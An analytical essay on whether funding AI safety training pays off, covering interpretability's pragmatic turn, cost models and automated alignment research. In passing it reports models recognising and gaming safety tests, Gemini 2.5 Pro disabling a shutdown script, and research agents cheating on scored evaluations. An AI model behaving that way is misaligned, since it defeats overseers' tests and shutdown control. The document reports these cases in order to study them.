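By the time of Wiblin's interview, Nanda believed that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". He leads the Google DeepMind team, which had aimed at complete reverse-engineering, a near-total account of how a neural network computes its answers. In its December 2025 statement, the team said it had been disappointed with the progress of such work, both its own and other people's. It now picks problems that it thinks matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. Nanda described the same change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the statement appeared.

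In the same statement, the team said that interpretability researchers' "skills, tools and tastes" transfer well to important problems outside the classic work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes pragmatic interpretability as applying interpretability skills to concrete problems, and estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on it. The technical case shrank and skills became more prominent at about the same time, which is the pattern the check on growth is meant to detect.

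The Google DeepMind team did have new evidence about skills, though, mainly from a project at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, a technique called steering, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind argued that interpretability researchers were the best people for this job because they are used to working with the insides of models.

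People with the skill completed this later task, which was outside the original research goal, but there is no comparison with equally able engineers who had never done interpretability. The method's simplicity also counts slightly against the claim. Lindsey's team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many components in the hope that each matches a recognisable concept, did no better, despite years of effort by the field. If one pair of prompts is enough, a good engineer from another field might learn the technique quickly.

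The check for easier routes supports the same conclusion. The team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased towards exciting, fancy techniques, and it now advises trying the simplest methods first. In one case, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and when the researchers clarified this in the prompt, it always complied. They didn't need to look inside the model. Their scientific habits helped, but the team concedes that these are hardly unique to interpretability.

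The team does best at saying what would make it stop the work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and predicted that classifiers built on them would work better on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't, and the team cut back the research. It also limits exploratory projects, ideally to two weeks, and recommends dropping any that have shown no promising results by then.

On the question about rivals, Nanda's team accepts that people in every area of safety should do whatever their skills suit them for. That is sensible advice for people who already have the skills, but it is no reason to pay a newcomer to spend two years on reverse-engineering to acquire them. A funder could agree that the team should redeploy its expertise and still decline to train more people in the same way.

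### Do safety tasks make capacity easier to test?

Judging work by its usefulness on safety tasks clearly helps in testing claims about tools. If a new tool can't beat careful prompting on a task that matters, its developers can't easily claim it was worth building. Google DeepMind thinks it would have struggled to reach any confident conclusion about sparse autoencoders without such tasks.

Although it endorses the new approach, the review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* warns that a proxy task may drift further from the goal it stands for as researchers optimise for it. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception.

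The team also lets researchers on exploratory projects choose the task after they have their findings, which makes a form of the original problem possible again. If a team could try 20 tasks, and each had an independent 5% chance of giving a positive result by luck, the chance of at least one positive result would be 64%. A team could guard against this by forming its claim from the first successful task and testing it on a new task chosen in advance.

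In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh objects that researchers can't pursue understanding and better scores at once. Interpretability work takes more resources than prompting a model, but is now judged against it on the same measure. Yogesh expects that only work that raises a score will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works, and wants researchers to commit to one aim.

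If Yogesh is right, the new standard could favour quick results over the slow learning that a capacity-building argument relies on. But some tasks measure understanding fairly directly. In one exercise the team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The exercise is very like the drill with a planted fault and has a similar limit. The colleagues had training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so a clever text search could find the answer.

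A proxy task provides a later job on which to test whether interpretability skills transfer, and a way to score it. But research teams normally use the same people to compare methods, while this test would need to compare different people on the same tasks. Researchers with interpretability experience and equally able engineers without it could work on the tasks for two weeks, using any method they liked. Judges who didn't know which group each person belonged to could then score the results. As in the practical test for the sandwiching engineers, about 16 people per group would be enough to detect a large difference.

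The organisers should also record which methods people used. If the interpretability group won by reading models' written reasoning, its advantage would come from general habits of investigation, which people could learn in many other fields. People who choose interpretability may also have been better at such puzzles to begin with. To account for this, the comparison group could be applicants who narrowly missed a place in the competitive streams that Segerie complained about.

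## Weighing the capacity payoff in numbers

A blind comparison between interpretability researchers and other engineers would show how much the experience helps, but a funder also has to decide whether the gain is worth the money. For trained people, the capacity payoff is the number of people a programme adds to the field beyond the counterfactual, less displacement, multiplied by the value of their work over the years it stays useful:

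capacity payoff = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − d) × v × Y

Here N is the number of trainees, p₁ is the share who work in the field afterwards, and p₀ is the share who would have done so without the programme. The share of the extra roles that someone equally good would have filled is d. The value of one researcher's work for a year is v, and Y is the number of years that work stays useful, adjusted for loss of value.

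Nobody can put a reliable dollar figure on v, but a funder can compare programmes without one by asking how much each spends per extra researcher, or per extra year of research, as long as the researchers are of similar quality.

### The cost of one more researcher

Suppose a programme trains 60 people at $50,000 each, or $3 million in total. Afterwards, 78% of them work in the field, the same share as in MATS's first alumni survey. Of the applicants who narrowly missed a place, 55% also work in the field, and employers could have filled half of the trainees' extra roles with someone equally good. The example is illustrative, and no real programme has published figures for the last two inputs.

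| What the funder counts | Researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| All trainees who work in the field | 46.8 | $64,000 |
| Only those who would not have entered anyway | 13.8 | $217,000 |
| Only those who also did not displace someone | 6.9 | $435,000 |

The cost per researcher rises almost sevenfold, from $64,000 to $435,000, although the programme itself has not changed. The programme can calculate the lower figure from its own records, but the higher one depends on facts about people it rejected and people it never met. The higher figure may still be a good price for a researcher, but a funder who believed the lower one would expect nearly seven times as many new researchers from the same grant.

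The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges for cost and for trainees in the field are narrow because a programme can look up those figures. The ranges for the other two inputs are wide because nobody has measured them.

| Input | Example | Cost per researcher in a better case | Cost per researcher in a worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per trainee | $50,000 | $348,000 (at $40,000) | $522,000 (at $60,000) |
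| Trainees in the field | 78% | $357,000 (at 83%) | $556,000 (at 73%) |
| Extra roles others could fill | 50% | $290,000 (at 25%) | $870,000 (at 75%) |
| Near misses in the field | 55% | $263,000 (at 40%) | $1,250,000 (at 70%) |

The estimate depends most on the share of near misses who work in the field, because the programme's effect is the difference between that share and the fairly similar share of trainees who do. If 75% of near misses worked in the field, each extra researcher would cost $3.3 million, and at 78% the programme would add nobody. If the difference were the 5 to 10 points that an outside assessor credited to AI Safety Camp, a far cheaper programme, each extra researcher would cost only $1 million to $2 million. Following up the near misses would probably cost less than a tenth of one trainee's place, so it seems the best use of the first few thousand dollars of an evaluation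 budget.

### What a particle collider's trainees were worth

Economists have priced training on a much larger scale, at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists use this particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, to study the basic forces of nature with no practical application in view. In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) added up its costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025. They set the value of unpredictable future applications at zero and priced everything else they could, including free software, extra business for suppliers, public visits and the training of young researchers.

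They valued the training in four steps:

1. They estimated that nearly 36,800 students and postdoctoral researchers would train at the collider.
2. They surveyed 384 current and former trainees and asked how much the experience would raise, or had raised, their salaries. Those who already had jobs put the premium at 9.3% on average.
3. They added about 2.5 points because some trainees had moved into better-paid sectors, which made 11.8%.
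4. They applied that premium to typical American salaries over a 40-year career and discounted the later years.

The value of the training came to €5.5 billion, or about €150,000 per trainee. That was a third of the collider's total benefits of €16.4 billion and equal to 41% of its €13.5 billion cost. The expected surplus was €2.9 billion, which would have been a loss of €2.6 billion without the training.

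The premium is the weak point because it is mostly the respondents' own estimate of how much working at the collider raised their earnings. Florio and colleagues wrote that ideally they would have compared former trainees with similar people who had not worked there, but most trainees had arrived too recently. A student good enough to join a CERN experiment might have earned more than other physicists anyway. Respondents were supposed to allow for this, as fellows are when a survey asks whether they would have entered the field without a fellowship.

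The collider's surplus depends heavily on the size of the premium. If the training benefit is proportional to the premium, the surplus disappears once the premium drops to about 5.6%. In a related survey of 318 current and former students, *A "LHC Premium" for Early Career Researchers?* (2016), respondents estimated the premium at 5% to 12% over what they would have expected to earn without the experience. They also recognised that having worked at the collider may itself impress employers, in which case part of the premium is displacement.

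Delugas, Giffoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures*, criticised earlier estimates for relying mainly on interviewees' opinions. They used a new survey and a standard wage equation, which relates pay to education, experience and training. They estimated an average pay premium of 7%, with a range of 2% to 10%, and argued that most of it reflected greater productivity rather than prestige. Replacing 11.8% with 7% in the earlier calculation would cut the surplus to about €0.7 billion, and using 2% would turn it into a loss of about €1.7 billion. They noted that ambitious and able people are more likely to get training, which inflates such estimates, and left designs with a proper counterfactual to future studies. CERN employs one of the four researchers, and a project to plan its next collider paid for the work.

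Even if the premium were reliable, it would measure the collider's benefit only against not building it, not against another large physics project that would also have trained people. Training is still central to CERN's case. CERN Courier reports that a later study of the collider's planned upgrade attributed at least a third of the benefits to training and counted a premium for the 2038 trainees until 2080.

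### How long the skills stay useful

A premium that lasts until 2080 is a strong assumption, and an equally long one would be much stranger in AI safety. Skills in this field lose value as methods change, as people leave, and as AI systems learn to do the work. If the value of a researcher's skills falls by 30% a year, five years of use count as

1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 ≈ 2.8 years

and two years count as 1.7. A career without end would count as only 3.3, so nearly all the value comes early. By contrast, at a discount rate of 3%, 40 equal years count as about 24. Someone who applied the collider's assumptions to a safety fellowship would value it at about seven times as much as someone who assumed a 30% loss each year.

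In the example, $435,000 per researcher works out to about $157,000 per full-value year of research if the skills stay useful for five years, and $256,000 if they stay useful for two.

The 30% is a guess, but a funder can check whether its components plausibly add up to it. One component is the chance that AI transforms the world before the skills are used. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of this within five years at about one in five. He means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. One in five over five years is about 4.4% a year, so most of the 30% would have to come from people leaving and skills going out of date, both of which programmes can observe by following their alumni.

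Loss of value also makes speed more important. In the example, 33 of the 60 trainees would have entered the field anyway. Suppose the programme got them there a year sooner, but half of them took roles that others would have filled in that year. Their head start would then be worth 16.5 years of research. The 6.9 extra researchers, at 2.8 years each, are worth about 19. Counting both would cut the cost of a full-value year from $157,000 to about $84,000. A programme that aims for speed, as MATS does, could therefore be worth nearly twice as much as its extra researchers alone, but it would need evidence of the head start to show this.

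The time mentors spend on trainees offsets part of this gain. If each trainee takes two and a half weeks of a mentor's time, 60 trainees take about three years. If a year of a senior researcher's work is worth three of a beginner's, the programme loses nine beginner-years of work, nearly half of the 19 that its extra researchers will contribute. These figures are also invented, but few programmes publish data that a funder could use to replace them.

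### When AI systems do the research

How long research skills stay useful may depend most on whether AI systems can do the same work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic study of "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that try to correct known faults in other models. The study covered ten faults that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

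For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined results from three to five benchmarks, gave a method zero if it failed to improve on even one, and rejected methods that damaged general ability. The agents couldn't see one further benchmark for each fault, and the leading method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten faults.

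For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 human researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the scores and passed the check on general ability.

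Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them, as most researchers do. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors followed a bell curve, the top score would on average exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, the excess would be about one standard deviation. The 28 human researchers also may not have been the strongest available, since people at the leading companies have more time, resources and incentive.

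An agent still costs only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing used to train the small models, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, and one person's eight hours cost $1,200. More importantly for training programmes, Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that on faults with good benchmarks, a fairly experienced person's advice about where to start adds little. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups of agents had read the same survey of existing research.

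Results like these could change two inputs. They could shorten the useful life of skills such as tuning a model to score better on a known benchmark, and they could increase displacement, because the equally good candidate for a role may now be an AI system. If employers could fill 90% of the extra roles without the trainees, the cost of each extra researcher in the example would rise from $435,000 to about $2.2 million.

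### Judging and directing the machines

The opposing view is that people who can judge and direct such systems will become worth more. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute provide good grounds for it in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In the early stages of automation, they expect people to keep most of the fuzzy tasks on which the conclusions depend, such as deciding whether a better score reflects a real improvement, whether the experiments covered enough situations, and whether the combined evidence shows that a new model is safe.

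Several studies that agree are weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose five studies each find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03%. If the errors all come from one shared assumption, it is still 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-produced research to be more correlated than human research, because the agents share the same training. They also expect its errors to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers would notice and leaves the others. Some may be errors a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.

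Chen and colleagues broadly agree with this division of labour. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Their monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which shows why someone has to check the work. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

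If each person can direct more and better agents every year, a researcher's skills could gain value instead of losing it. Five years of use count as 7.4 full-value years if the skills gain 20% a year, compared with 2.8 if they lose 30%. The cost of a full-value year in the example would fall from $157,000 to about $58,000. Some of the skills that a single fellowship teaches will probably gain value while others lose it.

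This doesn't justify every training programme, however. According to Bowkis and colleagues, people are also unreliable on these tasks, and agents will later take over many of them. They conclude that agents must learn to do the tasks reliably, and they don't claim that more human reviewers would solve the problem. A programme meant to teach judgment therefore needs evidence that its trainees judge better. Its organisers could give trainees and applicants who narrowly missed a place the same AI-written studies, some with planted errors, and count how many errors each group finds. Beginners may also lose a way to learn judgment. Their first job is often a well-defined experiment of the kind the agents did, and many senior researchers presumably learned judgment from such experiments.

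### Growing the field early, doing the work late

An older argument favours training people early, although loss of value seems to favour training them as late as possible. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) compares people looking at distant threats to a nearsighted person. A researcher who spends a decade on a distant risk may find that she chose the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or that others would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of direct work is therefore worth more when the threat is closer.

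Four other effects favour early work:

- Changing course helps more the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement, such as education, leaves more years in which to use it.
- Growth compounds, because people who join a movement recruit others. Ord thought one early hour spent on this could well produce a hundred later ones.
- Some work has stages that people must complete in order, so they have to start in time.

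Ord concluded that growing the field is worth doing earlier than direct work. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, and that immediate work on growing the field or setting its direction had ten times its later value. These were guesses, and he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

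His argument gives capacity-building qualified support. He allowed for some early research on specific problems, but only for its effects on direction, self-improvement and growth, which is close to the capacity-building argument for alignment experiments. However, he also thought that general-purpose resources, such as money, influence and committed people, hold their value best because they can go to whatever turns out to matter. A skill that closely matches one predicted task loses more of its value if the prediction is wrong. Closely matching the later task therefore helps a project stand out from its rivals but makes its payoff riskier.

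By 2026, Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. In *Broad Timelines* he lists training promising students in AI safety among the things that take years to produce benefits. Because he sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, a project that takes five years to produce benefits keeps about 80% of its value. He also says that direct work on safety is more valuable now because few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. So the advice to leave direct work until later is weaker than it was in 2014. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord favoured a balanced portfolio and rejected blanket advice to work only on projects with quick results.

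Cotra's guess that a strong software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months favours waiting to train engineers. If the skill loses 30% of its value each year, an engineer who trains now keeps only 17% of that value after five years. A funder who expects to need engineers in 2031 could save the money, see which skills matter, and train the engineers in 2030.

Growth could reverse this if today's trainees bring in others. Suppose researchers lose 30% of their value each year, and those who remain recruit and train new ones in proportion to their number. Early training beats waiting only if they add more than about 43% to their number each year, because 0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1. If they add 20%, 42% of the original value is left after five years. Ord expected movement-building to grow at double-digit rates, which could be above or below 43%, until the people easiest to reach had joined. He also warned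 that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

The guess about retraining has no data behind it and covers only machine-learning engineering. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra also made it conditional on organisations being able to take people on, and she considered the shortage of such organisations a big bottleneck. A funder who waits until 2030 will therefore need mentors and employers who are ready by then, and turning a beginner into a good mentor takes much longer than a year. If transformative AI arrived with only a few months' warning, even a six-month course would be too slow. These considerations favour funding mentors and organisations that can train people quickly first, and engineers later, once it is clearer which work AI systems can't do.
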